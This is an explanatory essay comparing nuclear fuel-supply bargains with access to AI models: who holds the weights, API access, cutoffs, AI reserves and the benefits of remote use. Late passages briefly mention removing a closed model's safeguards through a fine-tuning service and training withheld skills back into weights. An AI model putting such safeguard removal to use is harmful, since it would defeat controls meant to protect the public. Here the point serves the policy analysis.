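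In early November Iranian officials were reportedly reviewing new nuclear proposals delivered by mediators. Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026) reports that the main American concern is Iran's 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, which could be enough for up to 11 weapons if enriched further. An emergency supply of reactor fuel would not reduce that stockpile.

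Iran's public position had not softened by mid-November. Its foreign ministry said on 15 November that it was not preparing to suspend or reduce enrichment to reach an agreement, according to *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The secretary of Iran's security council also repeated that enriched uranium would not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. On 6 December the official news agency quoted Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi as saying that Iran did not trust the United States but was still ready to negotiate.

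Saudi Arabia moved closer to enriching uranium with American approval in July 2026, when the US Energy Department announced a nuclear cooperation agreement with the kingdom. Few details were public, but *U.S. Reaches Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia* (de Guzman, 2026) reported that the agreement could lead to enrichment there. Sources cited in Global News' *Saudi Arabia nuclear pact with U.S. may create path to uranium enrichment* (2026) said it would make an enrichment plant possible.

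President Trump sent the agreement to Congress in August, and a 90-day review began once the foreign affairs committees returned from recess. According to ABC News' *Trump administration sends Saudi nuclear deal to Congress* (2026), the administration said the deal still depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states established relations with Israel. In early December, AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, expected the agreement to take effect later that month but said the next Congress could make it difficult to carry out.

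If Saudi Arabia gets an enrichment plant, the UAE will have grounds to ask for new terms. The UAE may not want a plant, but its promise not to enrich will look more like a concession its larger neighbour avoided than a regional standard. Other governments considering whether to renounce enrichment could reasonably conclude that they would get a better offer by holding out.

South Korea's position has changed too. In 1992 it agreed with North Korea that neither would have enrichment or reprocessing plants, but the North went on to build both. South Korea became a large user and exporter of reactors while importing all of its enriched uranium, some of it from Russia. Its 2015 agreement with the United States left enrichment subject to American consent and set up a commission for the two governments to discuss it.

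In a joint statement with South Korea in November 2025, the United States supported a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes, but did not give immediate permission to build a plant. The United States also approved South Korea's plan for nuclear-powered submarines, which makes it harder to claim that South Korea's interest in enriched uranium is purely commercial. Even so, South Korea has a better civilian case than most countries, because it has many reactors to fuel and customers abroad who may want fuel with the reactors they buy.

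### Did supply promises change any decision?

No government is known to have cancelled an enrichment programme because of the bank or the other assurances. The UAE decided to renounce enrichment before the bank existed, and Iran kept its programme after the bank opened. Saudi Arabia and South Korea have sought enrichment even though the bank has held fuel since 2019. An assurance might have influenced a government that never announced an interest in enrichment, but there is no obvious way to tell.

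Dependable trade probably did more than the fuel bank to discourage enrichment, because a country that can choose between several sellers has little need to build its own plant to secure fuel. But like the bank, trade removes only that motive. A country may still want to enrich out of pride, rivalry with neighbours or a wish for a weapons option.

Researchers have also studied more broadly whether civilian nuclear help makes weapons more or less likely. For *Spreading Temptation*, Matthew Fuhrmann (2009) collected more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. He tested whether countries that had received more such help were more likely to start a weapons programme or acquire a bomb, controlling for other influences such as conflict with other states.

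He found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek a bomb, especially when they also faced security threats. He argued that this help gives a country trained people, equipment and experience, so a bomb looks cheaper and more achievable when its leaders later feel threatened. He concluded that even research reactors, power reactors and training raised the risk, not just enrichment technology.

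In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which supports nuclear work in member states, much of it in medicine and farming. They separated out projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle and found that countries receiving this kind of help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after allowing for other known causes.

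Both studies are observational, so the main difficulty is telling which way the causation runs. A government that already wants a weapons option has good reason to sign cooperation agreements and ask the IAEA for fuel-cycle projects. The help would then result from its interest in weapons rather than cause it. Statistical controls can reduce this problem, but they can't account for what leaders privately intended. Fuhrmann's count of agreements is also an imperfect measure of help, because some agreements lead to very little trade and others to whole power stations. Few countries have started weapons programmes, so a handful of cases can have a large effect on the results.

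Other research disputes how broad the effect is. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) found that only the most sensitive help mattered, such as weapons designs, bomb material or plants to make it. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Miller argued that such programmes add technical capacity but also attract scrutiny and make a country more vulnerable to sanctions, because it could lose foreign supplies.

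None of these studies isolates the effect of supplying fuel without enrichment technology. A state learns much less from buying fuel than from a reactor project or a laboratory, so Fuhrmann's result probably overstates the risk of supplying fuel alone. Miller's argument about sanctions even suggests that dependence on imported fuel could restrain a state. But that restraint depends on the supplier being able to stop deliveries, and customers want a supply assurance to prevent that.

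## What corresponds to fuel, and what to the enrichment plant, in AI?

A country that imports reactor fuel depends on its supplier for the next delivery, but nobody abroad can stop it from using the fuel already in its reactors. An AI customer may be in a weaker position if the supplier delivers only the model's answers rather than a copy of the model.

### Chips, training and weights

In their appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare the production of enriched uranium with the production of AI models. Mining yields a uranium concentrate called yellowcake, which enrichment turns into low-enriched or highly enriched uranium (LEU or HEU). Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and training on those chips produces a model whose abilities fall below or above a chosen level. Both processes are long, difficult and expensive, which gives governments a chance to monitor them.

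Sastry and colleagues admit that chips don't quite correspond to uranium. An enrichment plant changes the uranium that passes through it, while a chip stays in place and processes data. A chip is therefore more like a centrifuge, and a data centre is more like the plant.

Chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment in one way, because some steps in chipmaking depend on a single company, while each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect at a border.

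The more serious difference concerns the release of model weights, for which Sastry and colleagues find no obvious nuclear parallel. Information about bomb design has often not been enough to build a bomb, because the builder still needs the nuclear material. Model weights, unlike enriched uranium, can be copied, and someone who obtains them can skip the training and needs only moderate expertise to run the model.

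Their comparison stops at the trained model, but a supply bargain also has to cover what happens afterwards. This table extends it.

| Nuclear | Closest counterpart in AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge | AI chip | Chips also run finished models |
| Enrichment plant | Data centre used for training | Its product is a file |
| Enriched uranium | Model weights | Use doesn't consume them, and copying costs almost nothing |
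| Further enrichment | Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) | It needs no special plant |
| Power station | Data centre used for inference | It may be in another country from its users |
| Electricity | Outputs delivered through an API | The provider can read what the customer asks for |

### Are weights the fuel, the plant or the weapon?

The enriched uranium row is the hardest to settle and affects policy the most. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) treats weights as fuel. Belfield imagines the United States and its allies training a frontier model together. The project could serve every user from a central site or send the weights securely to a licensed host in each member country. He compares the second option to a central enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations. The hosts could adapt the model and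 sell access at home, while an international agency checked that they didn't copy it or train dangerous abilities into it.

If weights are like fuel, a supplier can hand them over under inspection, and a reserve of them could work much like the fuel bank in Kazakhstan. But nuclear inspectors rely on accounting, which works because uranium taken to a secret plant is missing from the declared one. A host that copies a set of weights still has the original, so an inventory would not reveal the copying. Inspectors would instead have to watch every route by which a file could leave. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, wants inspectors to make sure that nobody sneaks weights out of data centres on thumb drives.

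A reactor also uses up its fuel, whereas a model doesn't wear out however many questions it answers, so a host needs to go back to the supplier only when it wants a better model.

Weights are more like an enrichment plant in that a state with the weights, chips and electricity can keep running the model during a dispute, just as Urenco's founders can keep enriching uranium with centrifuges on their own soil. On this view, a supplier that hands over the weights gives away what it meant to keep, so a bargain based on the fuel bank should offer only the model's outputs.

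The comparison between weights and an enrichment plant is also limited because a model falls behind as developers release better ones, while an old plant still makes uranium that any reactor can use. Having one model's weights also doesn't give a state the chips, data and staff to train the next. Much like France with its sealed centrifuges, the state could run what it has but would depend on the maker for replacements.

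The third possibility is that weights resemble a weapon, or at least weapons-ready highly enriched uranium. Handing over even one copy would then be unsafe, and even access over a network would need strict limits. This comparison may fit a model that can break into well-defended computer systems, but it is a poor fit for AI in general, because the same model may also write software for hospitals, while a bomb has no comparable civilian use.

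For security of supply, model weights are best compared to the enrichment plant, because whoever has the weights can do without the supplier for a while. How dangerous the weights are depends on what the particular model can do. Someone has to test each model to find out, whereas measuring the uranium-235 in a cylinder of fuel is enough to tell how dangerous the fuel is.

### Nothing like the line between LEU and HEU

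Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that AI has nothing like the line between civilian and military nuclear technology. A model that helps scientists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. They draw the nuclear line too sharply when they say that enriching uranium to bomb grade and reprocessing have no peaceful purpose, since some research reactors have run on highly enriched uranium and some power reactors reuse plutonium. But the line exists for the fuel a bank would supply, and they are right that AI has no equivalent.

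The American company Anthropic has sold the same underlying model as two products, which its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced in June. The public got Fable 5, whose safeguards passed queries on some topics to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions on average. A small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas. The company kept this arrangement in November. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

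The safe product therefore differs from the dangerous one in who the customer is and which safeguards are switched on. Anthropic can maintain that distinction only while it runs the model. A customer with the weights could leave out any safeguards outside the model and try to remove the rest by further training, which Klyman and Piliero describe as easy and inexpensive.

A developer could try to make a true equivalent of LEU by training a model that never learns the dangerous skill. *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) discusses an early, crude attempt from 2019, when OpenAI at first released only the smaller versions of its text generator GPT-2. OpenAI expected these to write less convincing fake news, but they were also worse at most other things. More precise methods may do better, but anyone with the weights can still try to train the missing skill back in. A state has to own an enrichment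 plant to turn LEU into HEU, whereas changing a model takes suitable data and some chips, and a state that is running the model already has chips.

### The case against the analogy

In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) argue for dropping the nuclear comparison altogether. They point out that nuclear weapons need particular materials, which inspectors can detect from tiny traces, but think AI would be difficult or impossible to contain because it is software with uses almost everywhere. They would rather borrow from drug regulation, in which a product reaches the market in stages, and from the UN's climate panel, which assembles evidence for governments.

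Afina and Lewis make nuclear inspection sound easier than it is. Traces of nuclear material help inspectors at a site they can visit, but are little use for finding a hidden centrifuge plant. Their remark that there was no hard evidence of catastrophic risk from AI is also out of date. By 2026 Anthropic was warning that Fable 5 without safeguards could be misused to cause serious damage, though this falls far short of destroying a city.

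AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no input as easy to withhold as enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly moved advanced chips to China on a large scale, and better algorithms can partly make up for a shortage. The article also points out that even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the strategic value of AI rises gradually.

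These are good objections to a plan to stop AI from spreading by controlling what countries can buy. They are weaker against a supplier that keeps its weights and sells access, because that supplier needs to guard its own servers and limit what customers can learn from the outputs, but doesn't need to track anything in the customer's country.

Differences of degree between models both help and hinder such a supplier. A state that lost access to the best model could still get a good deal of value from a slightly worse one, so its fallback need not match what it lost. But if models that anyone can download are good enough for most purposes, a state has less reason to accept conditions in exchange for a better one.

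Critics also say that AI has had no event like Hiroshima to unite governments. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* calls it too simple to think that the shock of 1945 convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The failure of the Baruch Plan, proposed a year later, supports the paper's view.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works cover early attempts to control a new technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Fuel supply is not a main subject, though a few works propose sharing AI's benefits with countries that accept limits. Many of the 43 works' writers concede the main points made by critics of the analogy: software is hard to monitor, it changes quickly,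 private companies lead its development, and governments disagree about the danger.

Hatz concludes that the comparison is useful anyway. It provides cautionary examples of failed approaches and concepts such as deterrence, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The choice of works somewhat favours this conclusion. Hatz left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case, as well as works that made no explicit recommendations for AI, which would tend to exclude some writers who think there is nothing to learn.

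The nuclear comparison still offers useful warnings, even though software is very different from uranium. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that a proposal that locks in one country's technological lead will look unfair to that country's rivals. An offer of AI access without weights would invite the same complaint.

### Five forms of access

When Shevlane wrote about supplying AI without handing it over, OpenAI was offering its language model GPT-3 through an API, and researchers were mainly debating which of their results were safe to publish. He argued that they were overlooking the fact that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that a developer can let them use without giving them the information. He called this structured access and compared it to a keycard that opens certain rooms in a building.

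Structured access needs two kinds of control. Controls on use determine who may use the model and for what. They can be built into the model or into the procedures around it, such as vetting customers, monitoring for misuse and limiting the number of requests. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from bypassing those rules by altering the model or building their own version.

Shevlane doubted that a developer could get the same result by publishing only part of a system. Microsoft researchers, worried about offensive outputs, released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The chatbot was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had the full system, including its offensive outputs.

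A state might be offered any of five forms of access, listed here from the most controlled to the least.

| Form of access | What the user can do | What control the provider keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Chat product | Type requests into the provider's website or app | Sees requests, sets the rules, can change the model or close the account |
| API | Connect its own software to the model | The same, though it may not know who the final users are |
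| Fine-tuning through an API | Have the model trained further on the user's own data | Keeps the weights and can vet the changes |
| Weights hosted in the user's country under the provider's lock | Run the model on local computers without seeing the weights | Holds the keys, but not the building |
| Weights handed over | Run, copy and alter the model | Legal terms only |

A provider can offer different forms of access to different users. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (2024) gives the example of a company that shares a model's weights with a government safety institute, lets trusted researchers fine-tune it through an API, and offers the public a chat interface. A supply agreement could likewise give a country's defence ministry a locally hosted model and its schools an ordinary chat product.

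With the first three forms, the weights stay on the provider's computers. Local hosting under lock is a compromise that depends on a good lock. Shevlane describes, for example, encrypting the weights so that the model works properly only with a secret key, which trusted hardware can store. He still called local control an uphill struggle, because users have the computer in front of them. A government can do even more to break the lock, since it can seize the data centre and put its own engineers to work. If they succeed once, they can copy the weights without limit, which is more than a host would gain by opening a single sealed centrifuge.

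Handing over the weights with a promise of confidentiality is riskier still. According to *Democratising AI* (2023), Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model only with academic researchers and others it approved case by case, and they leaked onto the public internet within about a week. A government might guard weights better than a loose group of researchers did, but each additional recipient adds another place they could leak from.

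Shevlane thought a great advantage of remote access was that the developer can withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. For a state that relies on the model, this same power is the main supply risk. Shevlane also suggested that developers could use it to deny AI to governments that want it for political repression. That could be a very good use, but it would require someone to judge the customer's conduct, and buyers of reactor fuel have long worried about who makes such judgements.

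He acknowledged the objection that structured access concentrates power in developers' hands. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that one organisation could host many developers' models and decide who gets access to what. He also noted that publishing a model frees people to use it as they like but gives them no say over how others use it. For a state worried about a cutoff, the freedom to keep using the model may matter more than a say in the rules, since Ukraine's shares and votes at Angarsk gave it little protection.

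### AI access cannot be stored

A customer with API access buys something closer to electricity than to fuel. Like a power company, the provider runs the equipment, delivers the output over a network and charges by the amount used. In November 2026 Anthropic was charging $40 for every million tokens, or short pieces of text, that Fable 5.2 produced. The customer can keep using what it has already received, such as a program or a translated document, after a cutoff. But it cannot store answers in advance to questions it hasn't asked yet.

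Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, advises middle powers, meaning sizeable countries other than the United States and China, to import frontier AI instead of trying to build it. He warns them that "you can't stockpile AI capability", and he distinguishes three risks:

- The provider raises its prices or offers a weaker service. The customer can protect itself by making sure that its software works with several companies' models.
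- Supply gets squeezed because the exporter wants the computing capacity for its own training runs or its users at home. Buying from data centres in several countries helps, and so does having some at home.
- The exporter cuts the customer off completely. Leicht thinks no country can avoid this risk entirely, but it can run its most sensitive applications on secure computers of its own and keep a weaker model available from a close ally.

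A power company with fuel in storage faces no close equivalent of the second risk. A uranium supplier can put other buyers first next year, but it cannot give them fuel it has already delivered to the company. An AI provider continuously decides how to divide its chips among customers, so it could slow one country's service without formally cutting it off.

A complete cutoff also takes effect much faster in AI than in nuclear fuel. A loaded reactor can run for a year or more, and longer if the customer has stocks of fuel. Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes how Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users in June 2026, after a US order to bar foreigners from them, because it could not check nationality in real time. An AI customer without another model ready would have to negotiate while its systems were down, whereas a fuel customer can negotiate while its reactors keep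 running.

AI may also be harder to do without than nuclear fuel. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, according to AI Frontiers, and a grid usually has other power stations. A government that used one provider's model for tax, health records and software maintenance could lose all three at once if access failed.

### What could an AI bank hold?

Low-enriched uranium from the Kazakh bank would take time to be made into fuel and delivered to a reactor. A power company can usually wait, but most AI users could not, so an AI reserve would need to be already running or able to start within hours. It could plausibly contain three things.

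The simplest equivalent of a fuel bank is reserved computing capacity. Several states could pay for a data centre, or for the right to take over part of one in an emergency. This would protect them against reduced supply, and against a full cutoff if they also had a model that nobody could withdraw. But idle chips would be an expensive reserve because they lose value as better ones come out, while low-enriched uranium stays usable for years. The owners would probably have to rent out the chips in normal times, on terms that let them reclaim the capacity at once.

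A bank could also hold weights in escrow, with a third party keeping a copy and releasing it only under agreed conditions. Storing a file costs very little, and one copy could serve any number of countries if they had enough chips. But a supplier would take a much bigger risk than the companies that sold LEU to the IAEA, because anyone who obtained the file, whether a thief or a legitimate customer, would have the whole model. The escrow holder could reduce the risk from customers by running the model itself and giving them only API access. It would then need chips, skilled staff and the supplier's safeguards as well as the weights. The supplier would also have to deposit each new model to keep the reserve from becoming outdated.

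Suppliers would probably find it easiest to part with an older model, since others may already have matched its abilities. Leicht similarly suggests that European allies could keep a developer such as France's Mistral as a joint fallback. He doesn't think a weaker model is good enough for everyday use, because companies would lose business to rivals with better AI and a country's defenders could fall behind its attackers. During a cutoff, though, a hospital or tax office could probably manage for some months with last year's model.

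According to Leicht, open-weight models are usually about a generation behind the frontier. Anyone can already download them, so a bank that held only an older model would add little. In a sudden cutoff, a country would be more likely to lack chips to run the model, and software that already worked with it, than the model itself. The most practical reserve may be an open-weight model that runs on computers beyond the supplier's reach and that ministries and hospitals regularly test with their own systems.

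## Which benefits of AI reach a user who never holds the weights?

Someone who asks an AI model to translate a letter gets the same translation whether the model runs in the next room or on another continent. The same is true of much of what people want from AI, such as working code for a programmer, a clear explanation for a pupil, or a second reading of a scan for a nurse. Network access is enough for these users because they need only the output, which they can keep.

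Other benefits depend on holding the weights. This can help a clinic that has no internet connection, a ministry that can't send its files abroad, or a government that doesn't want to depend on a foreign company's permission. A weaker model's weights are sometimes enough for these users. A supplier that copied the fuel bank would withhold only the frontier weights, and anyone can already download weaker ones.

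### What outputs alone can do

In Ghana, a tutoring system called Rori teaches mathematics by text message to pupils with basic phones. It produced nearly a full year of learning for as little as $5 per student, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. In Bangladesh, using AI to read medical images let clinics screen 40% more patients a day for eye problems caused by diabetes. A clinic needs only each patient's result, so the model can run elsewhere.

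The World Bank advises most developing countries to start with small or off-the-shelf AI, and it prefers back-office prediction to chatbots that serve the public directly. Its examples are good evidence that AI outputs can help poor countries. Because the tools in them are modest, they are weak evidence of how much more those countries would gain from a frontier model.

A country can also build an industry on a model's outputs. The research organisation Forethought argues that AI creates economic value only in combination with things like factories, expert knowledge and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. The makers of general-purpose technologies have often kept only a small share of the value, so foreign businesses might keep much of the gain while renting the model. This depends on competition between providers, since a sole supplier could raise its prices and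 take more of the gain. Renting doesn't give a country an industry that trains frontier models, but Forethought doesn't recommend that middle powers try to build one, because catching up with the United States looks very hard.

### Who gets the outputs now

Microsoft estimated that 18.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026 (reported by IT之家, 2026). The share was 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South. It was above 70% in the United Arab Emirates and 64.3% in Singapore, while the United States ranked 21st with 33.0%. A country evidently doesn't need to train the leading models for its people to use AI heavily.

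A quarter earlier, Microsoft (2026) put the shares at 27.5% in the North and 15.4% in the South. The gap widened from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points, although use grew by a slightly larger percentage in the South. Microsoft scales these estimates up from activity on its own platforms. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

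AI use varies widely between countries. Anthropic's *Economic Index* of September 2025 compared each country's use of the company's chatbot, Claude, with the country's working-age population. Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as expected for its population, India 0.27 times and Nigeria 0.2 times. Use per working-age person was therefore about 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria.

Anthropic also found that 1% higher income per head was associated with 0.7% higher use. *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* (Strauss, 2026) reanalysed the company's data and found that this relationship does not hold among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. Language also affects use. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little digital text, even after adjusting for income and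 internet access.

Some countries have no official access. OpenAI publishes a list of places where it supports its API and may block accounts used elsewhere. The list includes Afghanistan but not Belarus. Anthropic bars users in China and some other places, and in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) it extended the ban to companies controlled from those places, wherever they operate. A state on bad terms with Washington therefore can't count on the leading American models even in normal times.

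Most poor countries face a more basic obstacle, a lack of internet access and computing capacity, which releasing weights would do little to fix. The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) counts 2.2 billion people offline and attributes less than 1% of ChatGPT use to low-income countries. According to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025), high-income countries had 77% of the world's shared commercial data-centre capacity in June 2025, and low-income countries had less than 0.1%. A government with hardly any suitable computers could download a large model but not run it for many people, so remote access may be its only practical way to use one.

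Price limits some uses of AI much more than others. Anthropic charges $40 for a million tokens of Fable 5.2's output. A country counts as low-income when its average income is below roughly $1,100 a year, and $40 is about 13 days of such an income, compared with under five hours of the average American income. A tutor's reply of 500 tokens would cost only two cents, but an AI agent that works on a program for hours can use millions of tokens, which most people in a poor country could not afford.

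AI abilities become much cheaper soon after they first appear. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Poorer users can therefore often afford abilities that were new a year or two earlier, though the latest models remain expensive.

### Confidential data and hosting in the country

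The law may forbid a ministry from sending tax or health records abroad. Cloud companies deal with this by running the model in or near the customer's country. Amazon Web Services' *Regional availability by models* describes three settings. A request can stay in one chosen region, move between regions in the same part of the world, or go to any commercial region worldwide.

Anthropic offers a similar choice in *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are*, which guarantees that storage and processing stay in the selected region. It lists Europe, the United States, Canada, and Asia-Pacific countries including Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and Australia, but not Africa, Latin America or the Middle East.

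Anthropic warns that regional service can cost more than its global service, which can send requests wherever there is spare capacity. Regional service may also be less reliable, because a ministry that keeps everything in one region can't use computers elsewhere when the local ones are full.

Hosting of this kind lets the country control where its data goes, but doesn't provide the weights or a promise that service will continue. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all users in June 2026, customers lost access regardless of where their servers were.

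Forethought suggests a stronger deal, in which a country helps AI companies build secure data centres on its soil in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. A company with expensive computers in the host country would have a reason to keep providing access. But if the company's home government ordered it to stop, the host could be left with chips and no frontier model to run on them.

Regional hosting also leaves the provider technically able to read requests. For military or intelligence files, a state may want hardware that hides its data even from the company operating the model. According to Gomes, most hardware protection of this kind still relies on ordinary processors, which run models about 12 times slower on average than graphics chips. This is practical for small models, but a state that wants to use a frontier model on secret files would probably need a locked copy in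 a building it controls, or the weights themselves.

### When weaker weights are enough

A tool for a remote clinic has to keep working when the connection fails, so its weights must be on the device. The World Bank describes handheld equipment that screens for tuberculosis without constant broadband. Models for jobs like this are small enough to run on ordinary hardware, and a country can build or download one without a frontier developer's help, so these users lose very little if developers withhold frontier weights.

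Adapting a model to local conditions often doesn't require holding its weights either. In Nigeria, a medical tool trained on data from rich countries recommended too many laboratory tests. Local doctors could supply better examples, and the provider could fine-tune the model on them through its API.

A language with little text online is harder to support. Developers may need to train the model further on a large collection of local writing, or change how it divides words into tokens, and both generally require the weights. Projects such as Southeast Asia's SEA-LION and Latin America's Latam-GPT have built on open models.

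Frontier companies can also improve how well their models handle different languages. Microsoft attributes part of Asia's recent growth in AI use to better performance in Asian languages, and the share of people in South Korea who use AI rose from 37.1% to 40.6% in one quarter. But a company has a much stronger commercial reason to improve its models' Korean than their Chichewa, the most widely spoken language in Malawi. Speakers of smaller languages may have to rely on local developers working with open weights.

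Independent safety research is different because researchers who want to know whether a particular frontier model is safe have to study that model and can't use a weaker substitute. They can test its behavior through an API, but to find out why it behaves that way, they usually have to examine the numbers inside it as it runs, and sometimes change them.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) suggests two ways to allow more of this work. Vetted researchers could download the weights under security rules like those for sensitive medical data, or experiment in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they don't handle the raw weights. A sandbox could be enough if it gave them the right tools. But a developer that ran the sandbox could refuse an experiment that might embarrass it, so an outside body would be a better host.

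### Could withholding weights backfire?

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open-weight models would hurt poorer countries and could make AI less safe. He cites a 2024 study finding that only 30 countries had public cloud regions with graphics chips. Governments elsewhere can't train large models, but they can download smaller ones and adapt them on ordinary servers. He expects that without this option they would rely more on foreign cloud companies, turn to suppliers outside Western regulation, or use unapproved tools, leaving regulators less able to see what was happening.

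The dependence argument is convincing, but the evidence that AI use would become hidden is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited chatbots. Neither case involved a government that had lost access to open weights.

He also points out that closed models can be tampered with. Researchers removed the safeguards from a closed OpenAI model through the company's fine-tuning service, using ten training examples and spending less than $0.20. But a provider can respond by screening later fine-tuning requests, which it can't do for downloaded copies.

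Gomes would let weights circulate and put the controls in the chips that run them. The chips could, for example, record large training runs and require a licence that they check offline and that must be renewed periodically. If the licence expired, the chip could slow down or shut off. This might suit a supplier, but it would bring back the risk that a state sought to escape by holding its own weights, because whoever renewed the licences could disable the state's computers. Gomes wants bodies such as the African Union to check compliance, which would help only if they also controlled renewal.

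He mainly objects to restricting models that people can now download. Much of his objection would not apply to a company that kept its frontier weights private and left existing open models alone.

Özcan and colleagues would base each release decision on how safe the model has proved to be. Most models could stay open, and vetted researchers could get some of the riskier ones. This is more sensible than treating every model alike, but it mainly serves researchers. A ministry that wants to keep hospitals running during a dispute would not obviously qualify for a restricted model. Özcan and colleagues also accept that some models may never be safe enough for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without those models.

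### Are open models good enough?

The think tank ORF Middle East claims that Chinese open-weight models are already good enough for most business work. It notes that DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, cost about a seventh as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. On OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, Chinese models' share of weekly use rose from under 2% in October 2024 to more than 45% in April 2026.

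This shows strong demand for cheap models, but not whether they do most business tasks well enough. OpenRouter's customers can easily switch between models, and two of the most popular Chinese models for coding were free at the time. Still, the claim is plausible for routine work. The World Bank found that people in developing countries have so far used AI mostly to look things up, write and translate, which rarely needs the best model.

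Open weights also leave users partly dependent on others. ORF Middle East warns that buyers can't see how the developer trained the model, so it may contain hidden biases or backdoors. ORF Middle East also expects American officials to scrutinise companies that adopt Chinese models on a large scale.

For some tasks, a weaker model is less useful when rivals have a better one. A bank's defences may fail against an attacker with a stronger model, whereas an adequate translation remains adequate whatever model a competitor uses. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about fifty organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which had found software flaws that experts had missed in 27 years of testing. The White House then blocked its plan to expand the group to 120.

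When ORF Middle East described the reaction abroad, no company outside the United States had publicly joined. Germany's central bank called for European access, India's finance minister held an emergency meeting with financial and cybersecurity agencies, and a Singaporean minister told parliament that the government had no direct access. Being able to download open-weight models evidently didn't reassure officials in these three countries.

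Forethought wants middle powers to insist on the same commercial terms that American companies get and comparable access for their armed forces. Its warning that the United States could eventually produce 99% of the world's output is very speculative. But even a modest lead could matter in cyber defence, where a defender needs to find a flaw before an attacker does.

This argument supports access to the best model more than it supports holding the weights. A central bank could use the model through an API to search its software for flaws, if the supplier and the supplier's government allowed it. Governments that accept the argument will want frontier access more, and will have more to lose if that access stops.

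### What remote access can deliver

| Benefit | Least access that is enough | Can remote access deliver it? |
|---|---|---|
| Software work, tutoring, translation, routine medical and scientific help | Chat product or API | Yes, for people with a connection who can afford it |
| Businesses that use AI | API, preferably from several providers | Yes, while providers compete |
| Confidential records | API hosted in the region; a locked local copy or the weights for state secrets | With extra arrangements, except perhaps for secrets |
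| Local languages and practices | Fine-tuning through an API; open weights for deeper changes | Partly, with the provider's help |
| Independent safety research | A sandbox that shows the model's internals, or a vetted download | With extra arrangements, for work a sandbox allows |
| Defence against the strongest cyberattacks | API access to a restricted frontier model | With approval from the supplier and its government |
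| Use without a network | Weights on local computers, often a small model's | No |
| Freedom from another state's rules | Weights and chips under the user's control | No |

Small open models can fill much of the gap in the last two rows, but not for a military that needs frontier capabilities on an isolated network or a government that wants the best AI with no foreign conditions.

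## Does keeping the weights central keep dangerous capability from spreading?

A supplier that withholds its model weights can slow the spread of dangerous abilities but can't stop it. Customers can misuse the service or train their own models on its answers, thieves can copy the weights, and other developers can reach the same abilities on their own. By common measures of overall ability, open-weight developers took roughly two to four months to catch up with closed models in late 2026, so withholding weights mainly delays the spread.

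### Misuse through the service

According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), a developer that publishes its weights has much less ability to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards. A company that runs the model for its customers can do all three, for example by refusing dangerous requests, keeping records, checking identities and closing accounts. When someone finds a way round a safeguard, the company can fix the safeguard for every user at once, but people who have downloaded a model can keep using the faulty version.

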